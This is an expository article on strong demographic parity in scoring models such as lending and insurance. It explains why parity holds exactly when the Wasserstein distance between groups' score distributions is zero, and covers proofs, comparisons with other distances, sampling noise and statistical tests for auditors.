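# Strong demographic parity and the Wasserstein distance between groups' score distributions

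## Scores, thresholds and groups: what has to be made equal

Strong demographic parity is a fairness criterion for statistical models that score people, for instance on how likely they are to repay a loan, do well in a job or make an insurance claim. A model satisfies it when its scores have the same distribution in every demographic group. For example, the same share of women as of men must score below 0.2, and likewise for every other range of scores. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics dating back to Gaspard Monge in 1781 that studies the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. A model satisfies strong demographic parity exactly when the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' score distributions is zero. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have used this fact to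 measure how far a model falls short of the criterion and to correct the shortfall.

### From scores to decisions

For example, a lender might train a model on past loans. For each new applicant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender then picks a threshold, say 0.5, lends to everyone whose score is above it and rejects the rest. A group is a set of applicants who share a characteristic that the law or the lender's policy treats as sensitive, such as sex, race or age. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whose scores are above the threshold.

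Suppose a lender scores eight applicants. The four younger ones score 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, and the four older ones score 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts two people from each group, so both selection rates are 50%.

Two functions describe a group's scores completely. The first, the distribution function F, gives the share of the group with scores at or below each value t. For the younger applicants, F(0.5) is one half and F(0.7) is 1, while for the older applicants F is one half at both values. The lender selects applicants who score above the threshold, so a group's selection rate is 1 − F(t) at any threshold t.

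The quantile function Q, the inverse of F, takes a rank within the group and returns the score at that rank. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) defines Q(u) as the lowest score at which F reaches u, which gives a single answer even when there are gaps between people's scores. Three quarters of the way up each group, the score is 0.55 for the younger group and 0.75 for the older group. F is more convenient for questions about thresholds, and Q for comparing people who hold the same rank in different groups.

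### Three requirements

Mean parity requires the same average score in every group. The eight applicants meet it, since both averages are 0.5.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates at one given threshold. At 0.5 the eight applicants meet that too.

Strong demographic parity requires every group to have the same distribution of scores, so selection rates must be equal at every threshold. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) named the criterion in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* and defined it as statistical independence between score and group, which means that an applicant's score alone gives no information about the applicant's group. The eight applicants' scores fail this criterion badly, because the groups' selection rates differ as soon as the threshold moves away from 0.5.

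| Threshold | Selection rate, younger applicants | Selection rate, older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 25% |

Strong demographic parity implies both of the weaker requirements, but neither of those implies the other. At a threshold of 0.7, the selection rates differ by 50 percentage points even though the averages match. If the best older applicant had scored 0.85 instead of 0.95, the selection rates at 0.5 would still match but the averages would not. Parity can also be required at several thresholds rather than at one or all of them. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) studies models that must give every group the same share of predictions below each of a finite list of cut-offs. For a model whose scores can take only finitely many values, a long enough list amounts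 to strong parity.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, so readers have to check the formulas to see which condition "demographic parity" refers to. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, use "statistical parity" for what Jiang and colleagues call strong demographic parity, and Chzhen and colleagues mostly drop the word "strong". Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, use "weak demographic parity" for equal means.

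All three requirements apply to the model's scores and the decisions that follow from them, and place no condition on the scores' accuracy or on real outcomes. A lender who gave everybody a score of 0.5, or drew the scores by lottery, would satisfy strong demographic parity perfectly. Two groups with identical score distributions may also repay at quite different rates. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) describes the criterion as equality of prediction distributions without conditioning on the true outcome.

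Other criteria take the outcome into account. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) describes two of the best known: equality of odds, which for yes-or-no decisions means equal error rates across groups, and calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group. A model can satisfy strong demographic parity and violate both. *findr* (2026), which proposes a credit-risk model with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between groups' scores, notes that its metrics capture particular disparities that an auditor can check but do not on their own establish that a lending system is equitable.

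### Why means and single thresholds came first

Training a model usually means adjusting its coefficients in small steps, each in the direction that reduces some total of errors and penalties. Selection rates are hard to use in this procedure because a small change to a coefficient often moves no applicant across the threshold, which leaves the rate unchanged, and the rate jumps when an applicant does cross. An average score changes smoothly. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) gives this as its reason for penalising differences between groups' mean scores, and notes that a strongly convex training problem (one with a single best solution that small steps can reliably find) stays strongly convex when the penalty is added. It also warns that equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates, and that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap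 in decisions.

This shortcut has been common for a decade. Jiang and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2017 that imposed equal means because constraints on the decisions themselves were hard to optimise. In regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no, Agarwal and colleagues found that several earlier methods relied on a few summary conditions, such as zero correlation between the prediction and the group. Strong parity looked even harder to impose because it requires a separate constraint for each of infinitely many thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues divided the scale into a fine grid, which turns the task into a classification problem with a finite number of constraints.

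Demographic parity at one threshold might be enough for a lender that never changes that threshold. But a lender that runs short of money may raise it from 0.5 to 0.7. In the example above, younger applicants are accepted at the same rate as older ones at 0.5, but none are accepted at 0.7. The applicants also change over time. *AdapFair* (2024) notes that a threshold that gives parity in one dataset may not give it in the next, and that small changes to the threshold can disrupt parity.

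Equalising groups' selection rates at one threshold can make the rates less equal at others, though it does not always do so. One of the methods Jiang and colleagues tested shifts all of a group's scores by a constant, with the aim of equalising selection rates at 0.5. They applied it to a bank's marketing data, where the model predicts which customers will take out a term deposit and the groups are five age bands. They measured inequality by adding up the gaps between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. At the threshold of 0.5, the total fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but its average over 100 thresholds between 0 and 1 rose from 0.134 to 0.367. The average also rose on a census dataset about income, but it fell on the study's other two datasets, which cover German credit applicants and crime in American communities.

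A second difficulty is that many people may use the same model with different thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues observe that in lending, hiring and admissions, people often make the decision using a score, and that practitioners tend to resist tools that give only a yes or no because such tools limit their autonomy. A loan officer who approves a score of 0.6 on Monday and rejects the same score on Friday is applying two thresholds, neither of them written down. The model's developer cannot equalise selection rates at thresholds they don't know.

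Some decisions use the score directly, without a threshold. An insurer, for example, charges each customer according to the predicted risk. In real motor insurance data analysed by Charpentier and colleagues, the chance of a claim within a year is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. An insurer can equalise the averages by raising every woman's premium by nearly 6% and lowering every man's by 3%. Charpentier and colleagues call this "perhaps a bit too simplistic", because it ignores every other difference between the two distributions. After the correction, the tenth of women with the lowest premiums may still pay different prices from the tenth of men with the lowest premiums, and the same is true of the highest tenths. Chzhen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a candidate's market salary, and the prediction becomes the offer. When the score is itself the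 price or the wage, its whole distribution affects people, and equal averages can hide large differences between groups.

### Distance as movement

If the groups' whole score distributions have to match, a lender needs a way to measure how far apart they are. We can picture each group's scores as a histogram built out of blocks, one per person, along a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the blocks must slide along the scale to turn one group's histogram into the other's. Computer scientists often call it the earth mover's distance, picturing a heap of soil instead of blocks.

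Suppose two women score 0.3 and 0.6 and two men score 0.4 and 0.8. One plan for matching the women's scores to the men's moves 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, an average move of 0.15. The other moves 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4, an average of 0.35. The first plan keeps the women in their original order, and on a single scale no plan has a smaller average move than one that does this. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.15. When the groups differ in size, each person counts as an equal fraction of their own group, and a plan may split that fraction between several scores.

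That figure is W1, the average distance moved. W2 is the square root of the average squared distance, so long moves count for more. For the same four people, it is about 0.158. Both are zero exactly when the two histograms coincide, because then nobody has to move.

When the lender's four younger and four older applicants are matched by rank, their scores differ by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. W1 is the average of these differences, 0.25, or a quarter of the scale. The two groups nevertheless have the same average score and the same selection rate at a threshold of 0.5.

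The Wasserstein distance also works with small samples, because it measures how far scores must move to make two distributions match. Total variation, another standard distance, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. It takes its maximum value of 1 whenever two sets of scores have no value in common, however close the scores are. This happens in the four-person example, where no man has exactly the same score as any woman. Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because lists of scores from real samples seldom coincide.

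### How the criterion took shape

Regulators compared selection rates long before computer scientists did. Del Barrio and colleagues trace the practice to a "four-fifths rule" that a California employment commission used in 1971. They credit the formal definition of statistical parity to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). That paper already uses an earthmover distance, but between groups of people rather than between scores, and it relies on some measure of how alike any two people are. When the distance between two groups is small, rules that treat similar people similarly also give the groups similar outcomes.

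Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, changed the input data by replacing each value, such as a test result, with the value at the same rank in a common "median" distribution. In their invented example, a man who scores 500 on the SAT, an American college admissions test, has the same rank among men as a woman who scores 750 has among women, so both scores become 625.

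In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues extended parity to real-valued predictions by requiring it at every cut-off, and gave an algorithm and statistical guarantees. The same year, Jiang and colleagues introduced the term "strong demographic parity", proved that it holds if and only if W1 is zero, and trained classifiers to make W1 small.

Three papers from 2020 extended the approach to regression. Chzhen and colleagues derived the predictor with the lowest squared error among those that satisfy the criterion. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently reached a similar result and expressed the exact loss of accuracy in terms of squared W2 distances. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, generalised the 2019 method to nonlinear models and other fairness criteria.

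## Why zero distance and strong parity are the same condition

The 2019 and 2020 methods all rely on the theorem that the Wasserstein distance between groups' score distributions is zero exactly when strong demographic parity holds. The proof uses a formal definition of the distance and a simpler formula that works when scores lie on a single scale.

Suppose four loan applicants in group A score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four in group B score 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each. The distributions still differ, because B's lowest score is lower than A's and its highest score is higher.

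### Couplings

Any plan for moving group A's scores onto group B's can be written as a four-by-four table, with a row for each applicant in A and a column for each applicant in B. Each entry is the share of group A that moves from the row's score to the column's score. Every row and every column must add up to a quarter, because each applicant makes up a quarter of their group. Mathematicians call such a table a coupling. When scores vary continuously, a coupling is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x has group A's distribution and y has group B's.

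The Wasserstein distance of order p, where p is at least 1, comes from the cheapest coupling:

Wp(A, B) = (the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of |x − y|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives W1, and setting it to 2 gives W2. Monge's original problem was narrower, because everyone with the same score had to move to the same place. That rule makes it impossible to turn a group whose members all score 0.5 into a group with half at 0.4 and half at 0.6. Jiang and colleagues credit the version with couplings, which allows such splits, to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942.

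The Wasserstein distance is also called the Kantorovich or Mallows distance. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, reprint a note by Cédric Villani, who calls the usual name "very questionable". Several people discovered the distance independently, and Wasserstein, whose name was originally spelled Vasershtein, was interested only in the case p = 1.

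### Two formulas for scores on one scale

In general, finding the cheapest coupling means solving a large optimisation problem. On a single scale it only takes sorting, because matching people by rank is always a cheapest plan. The distance then depends only on the two quantile functions:

Wp(A, B)^p = ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|^p du, over ranks u from 0 to 1

For two groups of equal size, the integral is an ordinary average. In the example, the differences at the four ranks are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, so W1 is their average, 0.05. The average of their squares is 0.005, so W2 is √0.005, or about 0.071.

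Groups of unequal size need one more step, which Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024) set out in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*. They cut the ranks wherever either group passes from one person to the next, and weight each score difference by the length of its piece. Suppose one group has two people, who score 0.3 and 0.6, and the other has three, who score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The cuts fall at one third, one half and two thirds. The four pieces have lengths of one third, one sixth, one sixth and one third, and the differences on them are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so W1 is about 0.083.

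W1 also has a second formula, which uses distribution functions and adds up over scores instead of ranks:

W1(A, B) = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt, over all scores t

For the four-score groups, the sum looks like this:

| Range of t | F_A | F_B | Gap | Width | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
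| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Below 0.1 both functions are 0, and from 0.9 upwards both are 1. The total is again 0.05.

The two formulas agree because they measure the same area. On a graph with scores on the horizontal axis and shares on the vertical axis, each group's distribution function is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The staircases coincide except in two places, where they enclose rectangles 0.1 wide and 0.25 tall. Adding up the enclosed area in vertical strips gives the integral of |F_A − F_B|, and adding it up in horizontal strips gives the integral of |Q_A − Q_B|. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025), which concerns a widely used Python library, adds that for lists of scores each rectangle corresponds to one move in the transport plan. Here the left rectangle corresponds to the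 move between 0.1 and 0.2, and the right one to the move between 0.8 and 0.9.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the areas are equal, but only for distribution functions that are smooth and always increasing. Real lists of scores produce step functions, so practitioners need a more general proof. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, proves it for every pair of distributions with finite averages, and the same argument shows why matching by rank is optimal.

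Wu's proof starts from the fact that the distance between two scores is the length of the interval of thresholds between them. The average distance in any coupling is therefore the share of pairs that straddle each threshold, integrated over all thresholds. At a threshold of 0.15, a quarter of group B and nobody in group A scores at or below it, so at least a quarter of the pairs must straddle it in any coupling. In general, the share of pairs that straddle t is at least |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|, so the average distance is at least the area between F_A and F_B. Matching by rank achieves this minimum because the only pairs that straddle t are those whose ranks lie between F_A(t) and F_B(t).

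For p above 1, the result is the same but the proof differs. *Wasserstein distance in terms of the Comonotonicity Copula* (2023) gives a version that draws on older work by Vallender and Dall'Aglio. With W1, other plans may tie with matching by rank. If two people with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 have to move to 0.4 and 0.6, each can move up by 0.2, or the one at 0.4 can stay while the other moves to 0.6. The average move is 0.2 either way. The average squared move is 0.04 in the first plan and 0.08 in the second, so only the first plan, which keeps people in order, is optimal under W2.

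### The proof

Strong parity implies zero distance. If two groups have the same score distribution, then F_A and F_B are the same function, so the gap between them is zero everywhere and W1 is zero.

For the other direction, suppose that W1 is zero.

1. The area between F_A and F_B is then zero. The gap |F_A − F_B| is never negative, so a positive stretch in one place could not cancel out against another. The two functions can therefore differ only on a set of scores whose total length is zero, such as a few isolated points. In mathematical terms, they are equal almost everywhere.

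2. Isolated exceptions are impossible too. A distribution function counts the scores at or below t, which makes it continuous from the right: a small enough step upwards from t changes its value by as little as one likes. Suppose F_A exceeded F_B by 0.1 at t = 0.5. Over some short stretch just above 0.5, each function would stay within 0.025 of its value at 0.5, so the gap would be at least 0.05 along the whole stretch. The area would then be positive, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a gap of any size at any score, so F_A and F_B are equal everywhere.

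3. A distribution function determines the whole distribution. The share of a group that scores above s and up to t is F(t) − F(s), and the shares in such intervals fix the share in every other set of scores. The two groups therefore have the same distribution.

4. An applicant's chance of scoring at or below t is now the same in group A, in group B and in the two groups together. Learning the group does not change the chance of any score, and learning the score does not change the chance of either group. Score and group are statistically independent, which is the definition of strong demographic parity.

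The second step matters in practice because lenders use particular thresholds. A zero average difference over all thresholds would not by itself rule out different selection rates at exactly 0.5, but right-continuity does. Whether the lender accepts a score equal to the threshold also makes no difference, because equal distributions have equal shares at each single score.

Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusion faster in their Remark 1 by using the known fact that W1 is a metric, and so is zero only between identical distributions. The four steps show why W1 has that property for scores on a single scale.

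The result holds for every p. The p-th root of an average of p-th powers is never smaller than the plain average, so Wp is at least as large as W1. If Wp is zero, W1 must be zero too, and the four steps apply. Conversely, if the distributions are identical, no scores have to move, so every Wp is zero. Charpentier and colleagues state the theorem for W2. Ye and colleagues also allow p to be infinite, in which case the distance is the largest single move under rank matching. In the example, that distance is 0.1, compared with 0.071 for W2 and 0.05 for W1.

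When scores have no fixed maximum, as with an insurer's predicted claim costs, their average p-th power must also be finite for Wp to be well behaved. Scores between 0 and 1 always meet this condition.

With more than two groups, strong parity holds exactly when the distance between every pair of groups is zero. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues divided people into Black women, white women, Black men and white men, which makes six pairs. Their overall measure adds up the pairs' distances, while Ye and colleagues take the largest. Both measures are zero exactly when every pair's distance is zero. Comparing every group with one reference group is enough to establish exact parity. If B is the reference group, then by the triangle inequality the distance between A and C is at most the sum of their distances from B, so it is zero when both of those are zero.

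The theorem is about the distributions that applicants are drawn from. Two random samples from the same distribution rarely contain exactly the same scores, so a small positive distance between samples does not by itself disprove parity.

### What W1 means for decisions

A distance that is not zero needs an interpretation, and Jiang and colleagues supply one in their Proposition 1. For scores between 0 and 1, they show that three quantities are equal:

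- W1 between the two groups' score distributions;
- the gap between the groups' selection rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight;
- the expected share of decisions that change when the cheapest plan moves one group's scores onto the other's and chance picks the threshold, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The first two are equal because the selection rate at a threshold t is 1 − F(t), so the gap in selection rates at t is |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|. Averaging this gap over a scale of length 1 gives the area between the two functions. In the example, the selection rates differ by 25 percentage points on a fifth of the scale and are equal on the rest, so the average gap is 5 points.

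The third quantity can be calculated one person at a time. To match group A, the applicant in group B who scores 0.1 has to move to 0.2. This changes the lender's decision only if the threshold lies between the two scores, which has probability 0.1 for a random threshold. The applicant who moves from 0.9 to 0.8 also has a 0.1 chance of a changed decision, and the two in the middle keep their scores. Averaged over the group, the move changes 5% of decisions. Jiang and colleagues use this link between score changes and decision changes to look for the target distribution that changes the fewest decisions.

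This interpretation depends on giving every threshold equal weight, which few lenders do. A lender whose threshold always lies between 0.2 and 0.8 would find no gap between these two groups. One that accepts only scores above 0.85 would accept a quarter of group B and nobody from group A. W1 is 0.05 for both lenders because it depends on the model's scores and not on the threshold a lender uses.

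Proposition 1 also helps explain why two groups can have equal mean scores but different selection rates. If we count a gap in selection rates as positive where group A's rate is higher and negative where group B's is, the average gap over all thresholds equals the difference between the groups' mean scores. In the example, group A has the higher selection rate for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2, and group B for thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9. These gaps cancel, so the means are equal. W1 is the average size of the gaps, regardless of sign, so it is never smaller than the difference in means. De Angelis and Gray show that the two are equal when one group has the higher score at every rank, since no gaps cancel in that case.

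Many scores don't run from 0 to 1. For these, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) show in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* that the average gap in selection rates is W1 divided by the length of the scale. On a credit score from 300 to 850, a W1 of 27.5 points divided by the range of 550 gives an average gap of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the predictions have no upper limit, there is no range to divide by, but W1 can still serve as an average movement in the prediction's own units, such as dollars of premium.

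The same formulas apply when a model answers only yes or no, with yes scored as 1 and no as 0. If 60% of one group and 51% of another receive a yes, matching the groups means moving 9% of one group by a full unit, so W1 is 0.09, the gap in selection rates. W2 is the square root of that, 0.3. Ye and colleagues conclude that the Wasserstein measure generalises ordinary demographic parity.

### Other distances are zero in the same cases

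Any metric between the groups' score distributions is zero exactly when strong parity holds, because a metric, as Wu defines it, is zero only between identical objects. Several papers therefore use a metric other than the Wasserstein distance. Chzhen and colleagues define parity as a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of zero, meaning that the largest gap between the two distribution functions at any single value is zero. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, uses the same distance to define approximate parity. Charpentier and colleagues start from a total variation of zero and then state the condition on W2 as a consequence. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) does not specify a distance in its definition and notes that the choice may depend on the problem.

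Four of the common distances have a similar structure, which makes them easier to compare. Each is defined by a family of test functions. To compute the distance, each function is averaged over each group's scores, and the distance is the largest difference between the two groups' averages.

- Total variation uses every yes-or-no rule based on the score, including odd ones such as "accept only 0.2 and 0.8".
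- Kolmogorov-Smirnov uses only rules with a single cut-off, so it equals the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold.
- W1 uses functions that never change faster than the score itself.
- Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance common in machine learning, uses functions built from a "kernel", a formula that rates how similar two scores are.

The first three families are rich enough to distinguish any two distributions. For maximum mean discrepancy, this depends on the kernel. With the simplest kernel, the product of the two scores, the distance is the difference in means, so it is zero for the four-score groups even though they do not satisfy strong parity. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical.

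The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities at each score. Like the Wasserstein distance, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. However, it is not a metric, because its value can change when the groups are swapped and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

The distances differ when parity fails. The table compares them for the four-score groups and for two simpler cases. In both simpler cases, everyone in group A scores 0.50, while everyone in group B scores 0.51 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

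| Distance | Four-score groups | 0.50 against 0.51 | 0.50 against 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.41 |

Like W1, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has a meaning in terms of decisions. It is the largest gap that any threshold can produce, while W1 is the average gap. It may be the better figure for an auditor who worries about one badly chosen threshold. In the middle column, a lender with a threshold of 0.505 would accept all of group B and none of group A, even though W1 is only 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, W1 is never larger than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Ye and colleagues also bound the distances in the other direction, but with a factor that depends on how wide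 a range of thresholds has the largest gap. Total variation is harder for a lender to interpret. Its value of 0.5 for the four-score groups comes from the rule that accepts only 0.2 and 0.8, which no lender would use.

The advantage of W1 is clearer when the groups' samples have no scores in common. Total variation is then always 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. An analyst can avoid this by binning or smoothing the scores first, but the result then depends on the bin width or the amount of smoothing. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance still works when the two groups' scores alternate, and reaches its maximum only when one whole group scores below the other. Beyond that point, it no longer distinguishes 0.51 from 0.90. Zhao explains the difference by geometry. Relabeling the scores doesn't change total variation as long as different scores stay different, whereas the Wasserstein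 distance depends on how far apart the scores are.

Becker and colleagues warn that, because W1 depends on the scale, a company could lower it by stretching the parts of the scale where groups agree and squeezing the parts where they differ. In the four-score example, suppose the company squeezes the intervals from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9 to a width of 0.01 each and spreads out the rest. W1 falls from 0.05 to 0.005, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance stays at 0.25. Applicants keep the same ranking, and a lender that adjusts its threshold to the new scale makes the same decisions as before. A company cannot reduce W1 to zero this way, because a rescaling that keeps different scores different cannot make unequal distributions equal. Becker and colleagues propose a variant of W1 based on ranks in the whole population, which such rescaling does not change.

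For training models, the important difference is in the gradient, which measures how a distance responds to small changes in the scores. Suppose the lowest applicant in group B rises from 0.10 to 0.11. W1 falls by 0.0025, a quarter of the movement, because the applicant is a quarter of the group. Total variation and Kolmogorov-Smirnov do not change, so training in small steps would not favor the new score. The Gaussian maximum mean discrepancy changes smoothly, but it levels off when the groups are far apart relative to the kernel's width. If the higher group in the last column of the table drops from 0.90 to 0.80, W1 falls from 0.40 to 0.30, while the maximum mean discrepancy falls only from 1.414 to 1.406. A wider kernel would help, but the user has to choose the width.

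The gradient of W1 also takes little computation. Jiang and colleagues show that each pair of people affects the gradient only through the share that the best coupling assigns to the pair. When scores lie on a single scale, the number of pairs with a share above zero is at most about the sum of the group sizes. For groups of 10,000 and 5,000 people, that is at most about 15,000 of the 50 million pairs. *AdapFair*, which trains a transformation of a model's input data, also uses a Wasserstein penalty with explicit formulas for its gradient, and describes the Kullback-Leibler penalty in an earlier method as less robust.

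## Measuring the distance, and what a small value guarantees

To check a model for strong parity, an auditor needs each person's score and group. If the two groups are the same size, the auditor sorts each group's scores and averages the absolute differences between scores of the same rank.

When groups differ in size, as they usually do, the area formula is easier to use than splitting the ranks. The auditor merges both groups' scores into one sorted list, multiplies the width of each interval between consecutive scores by the gap between the two distribution functions over that interval, and adds up the results.

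### More than two groups

For several groups, Jiang and colleagues define the strong pairwise demographic disparity as the sum of W1 over all ordered pairs of different groups. Because the pairs are ordered, (women, men) and (men, women) both count, and each distance enters the sum twice. Two groups with a W1 of 0.1 therefore have a disparity of 0.2, which is twice the average gap in their selection rates.

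With k groups the sum has k(k − 1) terms, so it can grow even when nobody's score changes. Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, and the W1 distance between their score distributions is 0.1. An auditor splits each sex into two equally large age bands, and then into four. Within each sex, all the bands have the same distribution of scores.

| Groups | Sum over ordered pairs | Largest pair | Average pair | Average distance to the barycentre |
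|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.05 |

The last column weights groups by size and measures each group's distance from the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of W1 distances to the groups. By the triangle inequality, the pairwise sum is at most 2(k − 1) times the unweighted sum of the groups' distances from a common distribution, because each group belongs to 2(k − 1) ordered pairs. In the four-group case this upper limit is 1.2, and the true sum is 0.8. Jiang and colleagues call it the pseudo-SPDD and use it because it is easier to optimise than the pairwise sum.

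The largest distance between any two groups is the easiest figure to compare between audits that use different numbers of groups. It also shows when a small group is far from the others, which a weighted average may hide. If 2% of applicants are at a distance of 0.3 from everyone else, the weighted average distance to the barycentre is 0.006. However, estimates for small groups are noisy, and the largest of many noisy distances will often be large by chance.

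### Sampling noise

Chance differences between two samples make the estimated W1 positive even when the true distance is zero. Because W1 cannot be negative, averaging estimates from repeated samples does not cancel this error.

The size of this error is easy to work out when both groups' scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the auditor has n people from each group. At a threshold t, each person has a probability t of scoring at or below it, so the share who do so has variance t(1 − t)/n in each sample. The difference between the two shares has mean 0 and variance 2t(1 − t)/n. For large n it is close to a normal variable, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected gap at t is therefore about

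√(2/π) × √(2t(1 − t)/n) = (2/√π) × √(t(1 − t)) / √n

W1 adds up these gaps over all thresholds. The curve √(t(1 − t)) is a semicircle with a radius of one half, so the area under it is π/8, and

expected W1 ≈ (2/√π) × (π/8) / √n = (√π/4) / √n ≈ 0.44/√n

If both groups' scores come from the same uniform distribution on [0, 1], sampling error alone produces an expected W1 of about 0.044 with 100 people in each group and 0.014 with 1,000. A W1 of 0.04 between two groups of 100 would therefore not be unusual, even with no underlying difference between them.

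For groups of n and m people, the same calculation gives about 0.31 × √(1/n + 1/m), so the noise depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Comparing 10,000 people with 50 is about as noisy as comparing 100 with 100. The noise also depends on how spread out the scores are. If all the scores lie evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the noise is a fifth as large. It is largest when half of each group scores 0 and the other half scores 1, which gives about 0.56/√n for two groups of n people.

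Sampling noise also adds up when a measure sums distances between groups. For four groups of 100 people, with all scores drawn from the same uniform distribution, the pairwise disparity has twelve terms and an expected value of about 0.53.

Subtracting 0.44/√n from every estimate can overcorrect for noise. If one group scores 0.1 higher than the other at every rank, chance makes the gap too large at some thresholds and too small at others, and these errors mostly cancel. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate would average close to 0.1, so subtracting 0.014 would make it too low.

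### Testing for equality and for closeness

A permutation test checks whether chance alone could explain the measured distance. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates W1 each time. With 999 shuffles, for example, the p-value is the number of distances at least as large as the original, counting the original itself, divided by 1,000. If the groups have the same distribution and the people were sampled independently, every assignment of labels is equally likely. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below the chosen significance level, even with small samples, unequal group sizes or tied scores.

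A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the distance. Becker and colleagues used permutation tests to compare men's and women's scores among people with the same actual outcome, measuring distances on ranks. In a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, a distance of 0.092 had a p-value of 0.09. In a census dataset of 32,561 people, a distance of 0.057 had a p-value below 0.01. The evidence for the smaller disparity was stronger because there were more data. A high p-value does not establish parity either, since a test on a small sample can miss a large difference.

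To show that two distributions are close, an auditor needs a margin of error for the distance. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Lp transportation cost*, provide one for Wp with p above 1. They prove that if the two true distributions differ, and under some conditions on their smoothness, the error in the estimated p-th power of the distance is approximately normal in large samples. For W2, the 95% confidence interval is

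W2² ± 1.96 × σ × √((n + m)/(nm))

where the auditor estimates σ from the two samples. As an example, suppose that each group has 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that one distribution is the other moved up by 0.1. Then σ is 0.04, and a measured W2² of 0.01 has an interval from about 0.0065 to 0.0135. In terms of W2, that is from 0.081 to 0.116.

Del Barrio and colleagues also reverse the usual test by making the null hypothesis that the distance is at least some tolerance Δ. Anyone who claims that the model is close to parity must then find enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. In the example, a test at the 5% level would support the claim that W2 is below 0.12, but not that it is below 0.11.

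The normal approximation fails when the two distributions are equal, because σ is then zero and the interval formula no longer works. A permutation test is therefore better for testing exact parity. The theorem also requires quantile functions without jumps, which rules out scores with only a few possible values. Estimates of σ can be poor in small samples. In one simulation by del Barrio and colleagues with a true σ² of 4, the estimate was 5.98 with 50 people per group, 3.06 with 100 and 4.07 with 10,000.

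Gaps in the scores also make W2 noisier. If a yes-or-no model selects half of each group and the auditor samples 1,000 people from each group, chance alone gives an average W1 of about 0.018 but an average W2 of about 0.12.

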